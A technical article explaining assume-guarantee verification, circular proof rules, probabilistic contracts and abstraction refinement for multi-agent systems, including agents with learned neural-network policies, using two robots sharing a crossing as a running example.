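# Assume-guarantee verification and environment abstraction for multi-agent systems with learned agents

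## Verifying many agents one at a time

Assume-guarantee verification is a method for proving that a system of interacting agents behaves correctly by checking the agents one at a time. An agent can be a robot, an operating system process, or any other program that observes and acts. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including the other agents. To check an agent, an engineer states an assumption about how its environment behaves, as a logical formula or a small model, and proves that the agent keeps a required property, called its guarantee, as long as the assumption holds. The engineer must then discharge the assumption, which means proving that the real environment satisfies it. Together, the two proofs show that the whole system has the property, provided the argument is not circular.

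The method was developed for concurrent programs and circuits, whose designers can write out each part as a state machine. Engineers now also build agents with learned policies. A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps an agent's observations or history to an action. Nobody can write out its behaviour state by state, which makes parts of the method hard to apply.

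### Model checking and a crossing for two robots

Many of the proofs come from model checking, an automatic search that dates from the early 1980s. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, defines the problem as deciding whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite transition system. A transition system is a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are possible steps. Each state is labeled with the basic facts that are true there. The formula is written in a temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every moment from now on, and F p means that p holds at some moment from now on. An A in front of either operator means "along every future", and an E means "along some future".

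To find the states from which p is inevitable, the program starts with the set of states where p already holds, adds every state whose successors all lie in the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. For CTL, a widely used temporal logic, the running time is proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the formula. When a property that must hold in all futures fails, most tools print a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

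The running example is two robots that share a single-lane crossing. Each robot is away, at its entrance, or inside. A robot at its entrance may enter or wait. A robot inside leaves after some number of steps and is then away for at least one step. A collision occurs when both robots are inside at once. Robot 1 has the right of way and enters whenever robot 2 is not inside. Robot 2 enters only when robot 1 is away.

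Checking the two robots together requires their parallel composition. *SAT-Based ATL Satisfiability Checking* (2020) defines a synchronous form in which a global state is a tuple with one local state for each agent, and every agent performs one action at each step. The crossing therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. Starting with both robots away, a model checker can reach eight of them, all except the collision.

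### State explosion

Nine states are easy to enumerate. On a 20 by 20 grid, however, each robot has 400 possible positions. Two robots have 160,000 joint positions and three have 64 million, well past the million or so states for which Clarke and colleagues consider plain enumeration adequate. Five robots have 400⁵, or about 10¹³, which would take about ten terabytes to list at one byte per joint position. If each robot also has ten battery levels and a flag for whether it carries a load, the number of joint states rises to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

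This growth is called state explosion, because n components with m states each can have mⁿ joint states. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that it often makes model checking infeasible beyond a few agents. No method can avoid it in the worst case unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports that the difficulty of checking such systems from their agent-by-agent descriptions ranges from PSPACE-complete (solvable with modest memory but, as far as anyone knows, not in reasonable time) to undecidable.

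Despite the worst-case limits, symbolic model checkers have handled systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states by using compact formulas to represent large sets of states. For a certain class of systems, Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead compute a cutoff, a number of agents such that a proof for that many covers any number.

Checking one agent at a time can avoid exponential growth in the number of joint states as agents are added. Suppose that an assumption with ten states is enough for each robot on the grid. Each check then involves at most 400 × 10 = 4,000 joint states, and five checks involve at most 20,000 in total. These figures exclude the work of finding and discharging the assumptions, where the record is mixed. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, judged that assume-guarantee methods had fallen short of early expectations, partly because constructing the assumptions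 can take as much work as checking the whole system. He expected progress from methods limited to one class of property or one kind of architecture, and cited as evidence D-Finder, a tool that looks only for deadlocks. D-Finder checks that no component blocks by itself, then looks for cycles in the graph of interactions between components. If there are none, the whole system is free of deadlock, and the tool has shown this without building the joint state space.

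### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "the robots never collide" at the crossing. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "a robot that reaches its entrance eventually gets in."

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to an execution that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the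 intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The difference affects what we can learn from observation. A finite log of the crossing can be enough to establish that a collision happened, but never that robot 2 will not get in, because robot 1 might still leave after the log ends. The same limit applies to assumptions. Robot 2's progress depends on robot 1 always leaving the crossing eventually, and we can neither refute nor establish that by watching robot 1, however long we watch.

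Lamport's paper also uses a small example to show why checking each part alone is not enough. A producer process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, a consumer process takes them out, and the goal is to prove that the number in the buffer stays between 0 and b. Lamport attached a condition to each arrow of each process's flowchart and verified each flowchart by itself. But either process could still falsify one of the other's conditions after it had become true, so he went through each flowchart again, box by box, to show that no step does this. Checking one process's conditions this way requires the other process's flowchart, and a neural network has no flowchart with boxes that a person could usefully annotate.

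### Over-approximation

An assumption about robot 2 can be an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real robot and possibly others. The coarsest one lets robot 2 enter whenever it is at its entrance. A finer one lets it enter only while robot 1 is away but doesn't require it to, whereas the real robot 2 always enters when it can. A simplified model that replaces an agent's environment in this way is called an environment abstraction.

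Proofs of safety carry over from such a model to the real system. Clarke and colleagues give the conditions in terms of a mapping from real states to abstract ones:

- The real starting state maps to the abstract starting state.
- For every real step from s to t, the abstract model has a step from the image of s to the image of t.
- A state and its image agree on every fact that the property mentions.

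If each state in a real run is replaced by its image, the first two conditions ensure that the result is a run of the abstract model, and the third ensures that it has the same labels. Any real run that ends in a collision therefore corresponds to an abstract run that also ends in one. So if the model checker finds no collision in the abstract model, no real run ends in a collision.

The reverse does not hold, because the abstract model can allow violations that the real system cannot produce. These are called spurious counterexamples. For example, when robot 1 is checked against the coarsest model of robot 2, the tool reports a collision in which both robots stand at their entrances and both enter. The real robot 2 would have waited. The usual response is to replay the run on the real system and, if it is spurious, add detail to the model only at that point (lazy refinement). Here the finer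 model is enough for the proof to succeed, because robot 2 can no longer enter while robot 1 is at its entrance or inside, and robot 1 never enters while robot 2 is inside.

The theorem covers properties of all futures, including liveness properties, but liveness properties are often impossible to prove from a coarse model. The finer model allows robot 2 to wait forever, so it cannot be used to prove that robot 2 eventually crosses. Claims that some future exists do not carry over to the real system, because an abstract model may contain a route across for robot 1 that relies on a move the real robot 2 never makes.

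### Chance

A Markov decision process adds probabilities to a transition system, which records only what can happen. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action leads to the next state according to a probability distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a 3 by 2 grid. In one state the robot can try to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4. A strategy, or policy, is a rule that picks the action based on what has happened so far. Once the strategy is fixed, every event has a definite probability. Verifying a claim such as "the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8" means showing that it holds under every strategy.

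If robot 1's policy is fixed and robot 2's choices are left open, a bound that holds for every strategy holds whatever robot 2 does. This is again an over-approximation, and it has the same weakness, since the worst possible behavior may be far worse than what robot 2 actually does. An exact model of robot 2 would give a tighter bound, if one were available.

### When the other agent is a neural network

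Suppose a trained network replaces robot 2's hand-written rule and reads ten distance sensors, each with 256 possible values. Writing its policy as a complete table from observations to actions would take 256¹⁰ rows, about 10²⁴, which is too many to enumerate. If the network also uses the four previous sets of readings, the table exceeds 10¹²⁰ rows, and with real-valued sensors it is infinite.

Symbolic tools have coped with numbers like these because circuits and protocols have a regular structure that a compact formula can capture. Training does not guarantee that a network will have such structure. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that computing exactly which inputs lead a network to an unsafe action is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Ordinary model checking is also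 hard in the worst case, so their timings are more informative than the complexity result. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. A sampling-based method found about 90% of the unsafe set in 0.3 seconds, but without a guarantee that every input it marked was unsafe.

The kind of access a verifier has then affects what it can prove about robot 2, such as the assumption that robot 2 never enters while robot 1 is at its entrance or inside.

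When its weights are available, robot 2 is a known-weights policy, an explicit mathematical function. An analyst can bound its output over a whole region of inputs without listing them, and so try to show that "wait" scores higher than "enter" for every sensor reading that robot 1 could cause from its entrance. The bounds contain every output the network can produce for those inputs and may include some it cannot, so they are an over-approximation and a proof based on them is sound. The analyst still has to specify which readings robot 1 could cause, and analysing the network does not establish that claim about the sensors.

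A supplier may instead deliver robot 2 as a sealed controller. The verifier can run this query-only policy on inputs of its choice but cannot inspect it. Suppose robot 2 waits correctly in 10,000 independent trials, drawn from the conditions it will meet in service. The verifier can then be 95% confident that it enters wrongly in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. At a crossing with 1,000 such encounters a day, that bound still allows a wrong entry every three or four days. As Marzari and colleagues put it, sampling gives formal confidence and not absolute safety. A model that contains only the behaviour seen in the trials can also make the system look safer than it is, because it may leave out a run that ends in a collision.

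The policy at the crossing may not be one that anyone has examined. Robot 2's owner may retrain it every night, or another company's robot may arrive next year. The old weights and test results then describe a different policy, so verification can rely only on what holds for every possible robot 2, such as a maximum speed or a rule that an external device enforces.

Marzari and colleagues leave open when checking each agent separately is enough to show that a team is safe. Their formulation for cooperative teams counts a violation whenever any one agent's action is unsafe by itself, so the team's result is that of its worst agent and the checks can run in parallel. The crossing does not fit this formulation, because "enter" is safe for either robot alone and causes a collision only when both choose it. Checking one robot therefore requires information about the other, which assume-guarantee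 verification supplies through the assumption.

Checking robot 1 against the assumption involves only robot 1 and the assumption's states, not robot 2's network. But writing a good assumption, discharging it, and deciding whether a counterexample is spurious all depend on what robot 2 does. Which of these steps need an explicit list of its behaviours, and which can use bounds, samples or an enforced rule instead?

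## Proof rules that let one agent rely on another

A contract is usually written as a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, where M is the agent, A its assumption and G its guarantee. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou et al., 2008) defines the triple as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. Because this definition covers all possible environments, a proof of the triple can use nothing about the other agents except A. If A is "true", M must satisfy G in every environment.

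Contracts of this kind date from the early 1980s. Misra and Chandy used them in 1981 for processes that exchange messages, Jones in 1983 for programs that share variables, and Pnueli in 1985 for programs specified in temporal logic.

When A, M and G are finite machines and G is a safety property, a model checker can decide whether the triple is true. It converts G into a machine that follows the run and moves to an error state at the first violation, then composes this machine with A and M and searches for the error state. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the triple is true exactly when the error state is unreachable.

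### One agent relies on the other

The simplest rule combines two triples:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: agent 1 keeps P in any system that satisfies A.
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: agent 2 keeps A in any system at all.
- Conclusion, ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the two agents running in parallel keep P.

Any system that contains both agents satisfies A because it contains Agent 2. Since the system satisfies A and contains Agent 1, it also satisfies P.

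At the crossing, P is "the robots are never inside together" and A is "robot 2 never enters while robot 1 is at its entrance or inside". Robot 2 enters only when robot 1 is away, so it satisfies A in any environment. Under A, the robots could be inside together only if robot 1 entered while robot 2 was inside, which robot 1 never does. The check on robot 1 uses no fact about robot 2 except A, so robot 2's owner can rewrite its software without invalidating the check, as long as the new version still satisfies A.

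If the two agents together satisfy P, some assumption always makes the rule work, because M₂ itself can serve as A, although using M₂ saves no effort. A useful assumption leaves out most of M₂'s detail but is still strong enough to guarantee that agent 1 satisfies P. Păsăreanu and colleagues automate the search for such assumptions because, they report, finding them by hand is difficult. In their experience, this simple rule has been the most useful for safety properties.

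The rule extends to longer chains. Suppose that robot 2 cannot see robot 1 and instead watches a warning lamp that robot 1 controls. Three checks then prove that the robots never collide:

- Robot 1, in any environment, keeps the lamp lit whenever it is at its entrance or inside.
- Robot 2 never enters at those times, if the lamp is lit at those times.
- Robot 1 never collides with robot 2, if robot 2 never enters at those times.

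Păsăreanu and colleagues call this pattern circular because the same agent appears at the start and end of the argument. The reasoning itself is not circular, since robot 1's handling of the lamp does not depend on anything robot 2 does.

### Each agent relies on the other

In some systems, every agent's guarantee depends on how another agent behaves. Suppose both robots start at 1 metre per second on their way to the crossing, and each copies the other's speed from one step earlier. Neither will ever go faster than 1 metre per second, but neither can guarantee this alone, because each would speed up if the other did.

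In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) state a general principle for concluding that a whole system keeps its guarantee. Each component must keep its own guarantee under its own assumption, and each assumption must follow from the guarantees of all the components together with whatever the designer assumes about the outside world. As they point out, this reasoning is circular, because it uses the guarantees to establish the assumptions and the assumptions to establish the guarantees, and it is not valid in general.

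It becomes valid for safety when each promise depends only on the past. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, express this with an operator read as "constrains": q constrains p if p holds at every step before which q has always held. In temporal logic this is ¬(q U ¬p), where U means "until". At the first step there is no past, so p must hold there unconditionally. The circular rule for two agents is then:

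- Agent 1 satisfies "g₂ constrains g₁".
- Agent 2 satisfies "g₁ constrains g₂".
- Conclusion: g₁ and g₂ both hold at every step of the two agents running together.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Both g₁ and g₂ hold at the first step. Agent 1's check establishes that if g₂ has held through step k, then g₁ holds at step k + 1, and agent 2's check establishes the same with g₁ and g₂ swapped. So if both have held through step k, both hold at step k + 1, and hence at every step.

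The one-step delay is essential. If each robot copied the other's current speed instead, both could jump to 5 metres per second at the same moment. It would still be true that each robot stays within the limit whenever the other does, but both would be speeding.

The delay also stops an agent from breaking its guarantee first and still meeting its contract because the environment later breaks the assumption. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), note that the obvious form of contract, "if the assumption holds throughout the run, so does the guarantee", permits this. Under that contract, if robot 1 speeds at noon and robot 2 speeds an hour later, robot 1 has formally complied. Abadi and Lamport instead require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption does.

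Circular rules are easy to get slightly wrong. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) uses the PVS theorem prover to verify that one such rule is sound.

A sound rule can also be too weak to prove a true property. Namjoshi and Trefler give the example of two programs that pass four tokens around a circle. Each program has a left and a right hand, every hand starts with a token, and the property to prove is that both left hands always hold one. The simple circular rule cannot prove this, because each left hand is filled from the other program's right hand, which the property does not mention. The proof works if each program also guarantees that its right hand always holds a token. Namjoshi and Trefler give a rule that permits such extra guarantees and prove that it is complete, meaning that it can prove every true property of the kind it covers.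 They also show that any proof by this rule can be turned into a non-circular one. In the non-circular proof, agent 2 relies on agent 1's whole conditional guarantee, which is that agent 1 stays within the limit as long as agent 2 has done so up to that point. Circular rules therefore prove nothing that non-circular rules cannot, but they are convenient for designers who think in terms of back-and-forth exchanges.

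### Why mutual reliance can fail for liveness

Now suppose that each robot waits at its entrance until the other has gone through. Each robot satisfies the property that it eventually enters if the other does. Both wait forever without violating this property, so circular reasoning would be wrong to conclude that both eventually enter.

The induction fails here because it needs a first bad step. A broken safety property has one, but there is no step at which "robot 1 eventually enters" first becomes false. Writing the promises in the "constrains" form does not help either, because robot 1 would have to guarantee at the first step that it will eventually enter, before it can assume anything about robot 2, and a polite robot cannot guarantee that.

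McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, repairs the argument by tying each promise that something will eventually happen to a specific time. To prove a property at time t, the engineer may assume some of the other properties up to time t and the rest only up to time t − 1. Every cycle of dependence between properties must include at least one assumption that stops at t − 1.

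Suppose that the robots use the crossing in order of arrival, that robot 1 goes first in a tie, and that a robot inside always leaves eventually. To prove that robot 2 gets in after arriving at time t, we assume that robot 1 gets in after any arrival up to and including t. To prove the same for robot 1, we assume only that robot 2 gets in after any arrival before t. Each full pass around the cycle leads to an earlier arrival, and time has a beginning, so the argument ends. The polite robots have no such ordering, because each one's entry depends on an entry that has not happened yet.

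McMillan applied the method to a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction may need another instruction's result, so proving that results eventually arrive requires proving that operands do, and vice versa. The instruction that produces a value always enters the machine at least one time unit before the one that uses it, which supplies the delay. The proof also needed fairness conditions on the arbiters, the circuits that decide which request goes next. It covered any number of registers and execution units and reduced to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each, which took 3.2 seconds in total on a 233 MHz Pentium II.

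### Guarantees that hold only with high probability

A robot with an unreliable sensor may keep its guarantee on most days but not all. For such agents Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, attach probabilities to the triples. The simplest of their rules has the same shape as before:

- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩≥p: agent 2 keeps A with probability at least p in any environment.
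- ⟨A⟩≥p M₁ ⟨G⟩≥q: agent 1 keeps G with probability at least q whenever A holds with probability at least p.
- Conclusion, ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨G⟩≥q: together they keep G with probability at least q.

A and G are safety properties whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. As in other checks on Markov decision processes, each bound must hold under every strategy. To test the triple for agent 1, the tool searches for a strategy under which A has probability at least p and G has probability below q. This is multi-objective model checking, since a single strategy must meet both probability targets. If no such strategy exists, the triple is true.

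For example, suppose that robot 2 respects robot 1's right of way throughout a shift with probability at least 0.99, and that robot 1's sensor fails during a shift with probability at most 0.002. If a collision requires one of these faults, its probability is at most 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, so q can be 0.988. The engineer need not guess q, because Kwiatkowska and colleagues also adapt the rules to compute lower and upper bounds on the true probability. In a longer journal version, they report case studies, some of them on systems too large for conventional probabilistic verification. Engineers at first had to write the assumptions by hand, but Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker later removed this requirement in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*.

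A simpler calculation works for any number of agents with circular safety contracts. Suppose that there are n agents, and that during a shift each one breaks its guarantee while its assumption has held so far with probability at most δ, whatever the other agents do. If anything goes wrong, there is a first step at which it does, and at that step some agent breaks its guarantee while its own assumption is still intact. Let Fᵢ be the event that agent i does this. Then

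P(any guarantee fails) ≤ P(F₁ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(Fₙ) ≤ nδ.

The second inequality is the union bound. It holds because the sum counts a run once for every Fᵢ that occurs in it, while the probability on the left counts that run only once. If each of five agents fails with probability at most 0.1% per shift, the probability that at least one fails during a shift is at most 0.5%. By the same bound, the probability of a failure over 100 shifts is at most 50%.

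Multiplying the agents' success probabilities is valid only if their failures are independent. For the five agents, this gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.499%, barely below the union bound of 0.5%. The effect of dependence is clearer with ten agents that each fail in 10% of shifts. At least one agent fails in about 65% of shifts if failures are independent, in 10% if the agents always fail together, and in 100% if no two ever fail in the same shift. The union bound is correct in all three cases, but in this example it is 100%, which is useless.

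The error becomes dangerous when an accident requires two agents to fail at once. Multiplying two failure probabilities of 0.1% gives one in a million. But if both robots run the same trained network, the same glare on their lenses may make them fail together, and the true probability could be as high as 0.1%.

### What the rules require of an agent

All of these rules assume that the agents affect each other only through a declared interface. Păsăreanu and colleagues define the interface between two agents as the actions of agent 2 that also appear in agent 1 or in the property. In one of their examples, two clients share a resource controlled by a server, and the interface consists of eight actions: request, grant, deny and cancel for each client. An assumption can restrict only interface actions, and the proof does not account for influence by any other route. At the crossing, an interface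 that lists only the robots' positions omits the radio channel. If robot 2's transmissions jam robot 1's sensor, robot 1 may enter at the wrong time even though robot 2 satisfies the assumption made about it.

Well-designed interfaces also keep proofs small. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that the extra promises their circular rule needs can always be stated in terms of the interface alone, provided the overall assumption is too. Someone verifying robot 1 then never has to describe robot 2's internal workings.

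The agents must also be able to run together. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example in which two processes share a variable, and at the next step one must set it to 1 and the other must set it to 0. The combined system has no next step, so it has no infinite runs, and any claim about all of its infinite runs is vacuously true. Namjoshi and Trefler exclude such combinations. Designers can usually avoid the problem by letting only one agent write to each shared variable.

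Finally, each triple must be checked. The soundness arguments above use only the meaning of the triples and, for the circular rules, induction over time, so they don't require an agent to have finitely many states. If a neural network replaces robot 2's program, ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ still means the same thing, and the check on robot 1 remains valid. Finite state machines are needed only for checking procedures such as the search for an error state. For the network, an analysis of its weights can replace that search, or a shield can enforce the assumption while the robot runs.

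Sampling is a weak substitute for a proved bound, because ten thousand successful trials bound a robot's failure rate only under the conditions of those trials. The probabilistic rule and the calculation for n agents both require a bound that holds whatever the other agents do, including behavior that the trials didn't include.

### Results for hand-written protocols

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) apply the rules to distributed protocols in which every component has an explicit description. They verify the protocols for any number of participants, so they cannot search every state and use inductive invariants instead. An inductive invariant is a formula that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the property being verified. The argument for robot 1 at the crossing had this form, because it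 showed that no step can lead from a collision-free state to a collision.

Invariants for whole systems tend to be complicated because every step of every component must preserve them. Dardik and Kang instead look for a local invariant for each component. Only that component's steps must preserve it, and only while the component's assumption holds. They prove that the local invariants joined by "and" form an invariant for the whole system.

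The first case study is two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases agree to commit or abort a transaction. A transaction manager may order a commit only after every database has reported that it is prepared, and the network may delay, drop or reorder messages. The databases cannot see the manager's private variables, so their assumption is about messages: if any database has received a commit, all have sent a "prepared" message, and if any has received an abort, none has received a commit. The network guarantees this on the assumption that the manager gives a similar guarantee, so the proof is a chain of three contracts.

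Endive, an automatic tool for finding invariants, took 34.8 seconds on the whole protocol. On the separate parts, it took 15.4 seconds for the databases, 30.4 for the network and 6.1 for the manager. Splitting the search therefore takes about 13% less time if the three parts run in parallel and about 49% more if they run one after another. The whole protocol needed 107 proof steps. The databases' part needed only 8, but the network's part still needed 86.

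The second case study is a version of the Raft consensus protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Endive failed on the whole protocol, so Dardik and Kang wrote an invariant for the protocol by hand for comparison.

| Part of the protocol | How the invariant was found | Clauses in the invariant | Proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole protocol | By hand | 17 | 1,686 |
| Record of commits | Endive, 19.8 seconds | 2 | 61 |
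| Servers' logs | By hand | 9 | 123 |
| Leadership and terms | By hand | 7 | 188 |

The three local proofs total 372 steps, less than a quarter of the length of the global proof, although their invariants have 18 clauses in total and the global invariant has 17. Dardik and Kang suggest that the local proofs are shorter because each can assume important facts that another component guarantees. For example, the proof about the logs assumes that each term of office has at most one leader, which the election component guarantees.

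Dardik and Kang divided both protocols into components and wrote all the assumptions by hand. Their method also needs a formula for every step a component can take. The author of a protocol writes those formulas. For a known-weights policy, the formulas contain every weight in the network, and for a query-only policy, the verifier does not have them.

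## Starting from a coarse environment and refining it on demand

Engineers have to find the assumptions used in the proof rules themselves, and Dardik and Kang wrote all of theirs by hand. Engineers can instead start with a coarse model of the environment and add detail only when a proof fails without it.

### Postponing the proof about the environment

*A Lazy Approach to Compositional Verification* (Shankar, 1993) proposes specifications that describe a component's steps and constrain its environment's steps. In a composition of two components, every step belongs to one component and obeys the other's constraint. Any property that follows from one specification still holds after composition, because composing only adds restrictions.

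At the crossing, robot 1's specification could include the constraint that robot 2 never enters while robot 1 is at its entrance or inside. Before anyone has written robot 2's program, an engineer can use this constraint to prove that the robots never collide. Once the program exists, someone has to prove that each of its steps obeys the constraint. In *Lazy Compositional Verification*, Shankar says the method's main advantage is that this second proof can wait until the design has enough detail.

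Abadi and Lamport (1994) argue in *Open Systems in TLA* that we must specify a system's environment before we can deduce anything useful about the system, because no system works as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. This also applies to lazy composition, whose abstract environment is a specification. In an assume-guarantee proof, robot 1's property stays conditional on A until the engineer discharges A, whereas lazy composition makes the constraint part of the composed model. The engineer can then prove properties of the whole model immediately, but must still prove that the real robot 2 satisfies the constraint.

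The proof that robot 2's program satisfies the constraint still has to be done. If the program breaks the constraint, the earlier result doesn't apply to the actual system. Delaying the proof suits a learned policy, which may not be final until late in a project, but the proof must cover every step the network can take.

### Computing the assumption from the other agent

Shankar's engineer still has to design the abstract environment. Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, compute it from agent 2 instead. Their method, AGAR, works on finite machines that synchronise on shared actions. Each state of the assumption A stands for a block of M₂'s states. A has a step labelled a from one block to another if at least one state in the first block can reach a state in the second by action a, with any number of internal steps before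 or after it. The loop is as follows:

1. Put all of M₂'s states into one block. A now has a single state and allows every interface action at any time.
2. Check ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ with a model checker. If it is true, stop, because the two agents together satisfy P.
3. If it is false, take the counterexample and keep only A's part of it, which is a sequence of blocks and interface actions.
4. Replay this sequence on M₂. Start from M₂'s initial state and compute, action by action, the set of states that M₂ could be in within the next block. If the set never becomes empty, the violation is real, so report it and stop.
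5. If the set becomes empty at some action a, the counterexample is spurious. Split the block before a into the states from which a can lead to the next block and all the others. Recompute the steps of the new blocks from M₂ and return to step 2.

The rule's other premise, ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, needs no check because every run of M₂ is also a run of A. This holds because A has a step wherever any state of M₂ has one, and it remains true after each split.

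The loop ends because every split produces two non-empty blocks. One contains the states that can take the step, which is why A includes it, and the other contains the states that the replay had reached, none of which can take the step. If M₂ has n states, there can be at most n blocks, so at most n − 1 splits. In the worst case A becomes as detailed as M₂, and no spurious counterexamples remain.

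### The loop at the crossing

Suppose the robots act one at a time and robot 2's program has six states. Each state combines robot 2's position (away, at its entrance or inside) with how it has marked robot 1 ("away" or "near"). Robot 2 marks robot 1 as "near" when robot 1 arrives or enters, and as "away" when robot 1 leaves. Robot 2 enters only from its entrance and only when it has marked robot 1 as "away".

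The interface consists of robot 1's arrivals, entries and departures, and robot 2's entries and departures. Robot 2's arrivals are internal, because neither robot 1 nor the property refers to them. Robot 1's program tracks whether robot 2 is inside, so it accepts a departure by robot 2 only after an entry.

With a single block, robot 2 may enter at any time. The model checker finds a collision in three actions: robot 1 arrives, robot 1 enters, and robot 2 enters. Replaying the first two actions leaves robot 2 either away or at its entrance, with robot 1 marked as near. Robot 2 cannot enter from either state, so the counterexample is spurious.

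The split groups the six states by whether robot 2 can enter from them. It can enter from the two states in which it is outside and has marked robot 1 as away, but not from the other four. If robot 2 is itself away, it first arrives, which is an internal step.

The second check succeeds. When robot 1 enters, robot 2 is outside and moves to the "cannot enter" block, where it stays until robot 1 leaves. Robot 1 never enters while robot 2 is inside, so this one distinction is enough to complete the proof. The same two blocks would be enough if robot 2 moved around the 20 by 20 grid, even though its program would then have 800 states.

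The resulting assumption is weaker than the one written by hand earlier. It allows robot 2 to leave the crossing and enter again while robot 1 waits at its entrance, because the "cannot enter" block mixes states with different marks. The real robot 2 never does this, and if it did, robot 1 would keep waiting. The proof therefore does not need to exclude this behavior, and the loop stops.

### Comparison with query learning

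Earlier tools built assumptions with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from queries. Bobaru and colleagues first compare AGAR with L* on a small message channel where inputs and outputs must alternate. AGAR needs one split and produces a two-state assumption, while L* takes two more iterations and produces a four-state one. AGAR's assumptions can be exponentially smaller because they may be nondeterministic, whereas L* can learn only deterministic machines, in which each action leads to a single next state.

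The larger tests include a petrol station, a user interface called Chiron and a module that shares out resources on NASA's Mars rovers. The first experiments on the petrol station and Chiron divided each system the way earlier work had found best for learning. AGAR did at least as well as learning in more than half of the cases, but it performed poorly when M₂ was much larger than M₁. With five event handlers in Chiron, M₂ had 129,228 states. On one property of that system, AGAR exceeded its limits of 30 minutes and one gigabyte of memory, while learning finished in 676 seconds.

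When Bobaru and colleagues divided the systems into parts of similar size, AGAR was faster than learning in 14 of 21 comparisons, and it used less memory and found smaller assumptions in 16. Some gaps were large. For the petrol station with three customers, AGAR took 3.4 seconds, while learning exceeded the limits.

Both methods can also start with only the interface actions that appear in the property and add others when a counterexample requires them. This helped learning more than it helped AGAR. With it, learning was faster in six of the twelve balanced cases, including one that took 7 seconds instead of 430. The results therefore favour AGAR only moderately, and they depend on how the engineer divides the system. They also come from finite machines whose transitions AGAR could look up.

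### Agents with random steps

*Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) extends the loop to agents whose steps have probabilities. The specification is also a probabilistic machine, and the system conforms if the specification can match each of the system's steps, including the outcome probabilities. This relation is called strong simulation.

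To build A, the tool again merges states of agent 2 into blocks. The probability of moving to a block is the sum of the probabilities of moving to its states. Suppose robot 2 wrongly enters with probability 0.01 in dry weather and 0.03 in rain. If the tool merges the dry and wet states, A contains both distributions as alternatives. A can therefore still match everything agent 2 does, so the tool again doesn't need to check the premise about agent 2.

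In a probabilistic system, a single run cannot serve as a counterexample because it records only one outcome of each random step. Komuravelli and colleagues instead use trees that keep the different outcomes with their probabilities, and they prove that simpler structures are not always enough. The loop again needs at most n − 1 splits, whereas earlier methods that learned assumptions for probabilistic systems were not guaranteed to terminate.

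With more than two agents, the tool can nest the loop. The assumption used for agent 1 abstracts agent 2 together with a further assumption about agent 3, and so on. This avoids building a large model of all the agents except agent 1. The table gives running times in seconds. A dash means the run exceeded two hours or two gigabytes.

| System | States in the whole system | Whole system at once | Two parts | One part per component |
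|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server, 7 clients | 186 | 0.8 | 37.7 | – |
| Rover arbiter, 3 users | 16,000 | 193.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Rover arbiter, 4 users | 120,000 | – | 15.0 | 34.7 |
| Rover arbiter, 5 users | 841,000 | – | – | 257.8 |
| Sensor network, 2 sensors | 7,860 | 4,700 | 79.5 | 694.4 |
| Sensor network, 3 sensors | 78,000 | – | – | 7,200 |

For the rover arbiter with five users, the largest model that the nested loop built had about 3,300 states, and the largest assumption had 16. The method is a poor choice when combining the parts causes no state explosion, as in the client-server system. One of that system's two parts has 3,645 states by itself, but the whole system has only 186 because the parts restrict each other.

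### Claims that some future exists

An over-approximation alone cannot prove that robot 1 has a way across. Shoham and Grumberg's *Compositional Verification and 3-Valued Abstractions Join Forces* handles such claims by giving the abstract model two sets of steps. A "may" step connects two blocks if some state in the first has a step into the second, and a "must" step connects them only if every state in the first does. For example, proving that robot 1 can cross after robot 2 has entered might require a must step that takes robot 2 out of the crossing.

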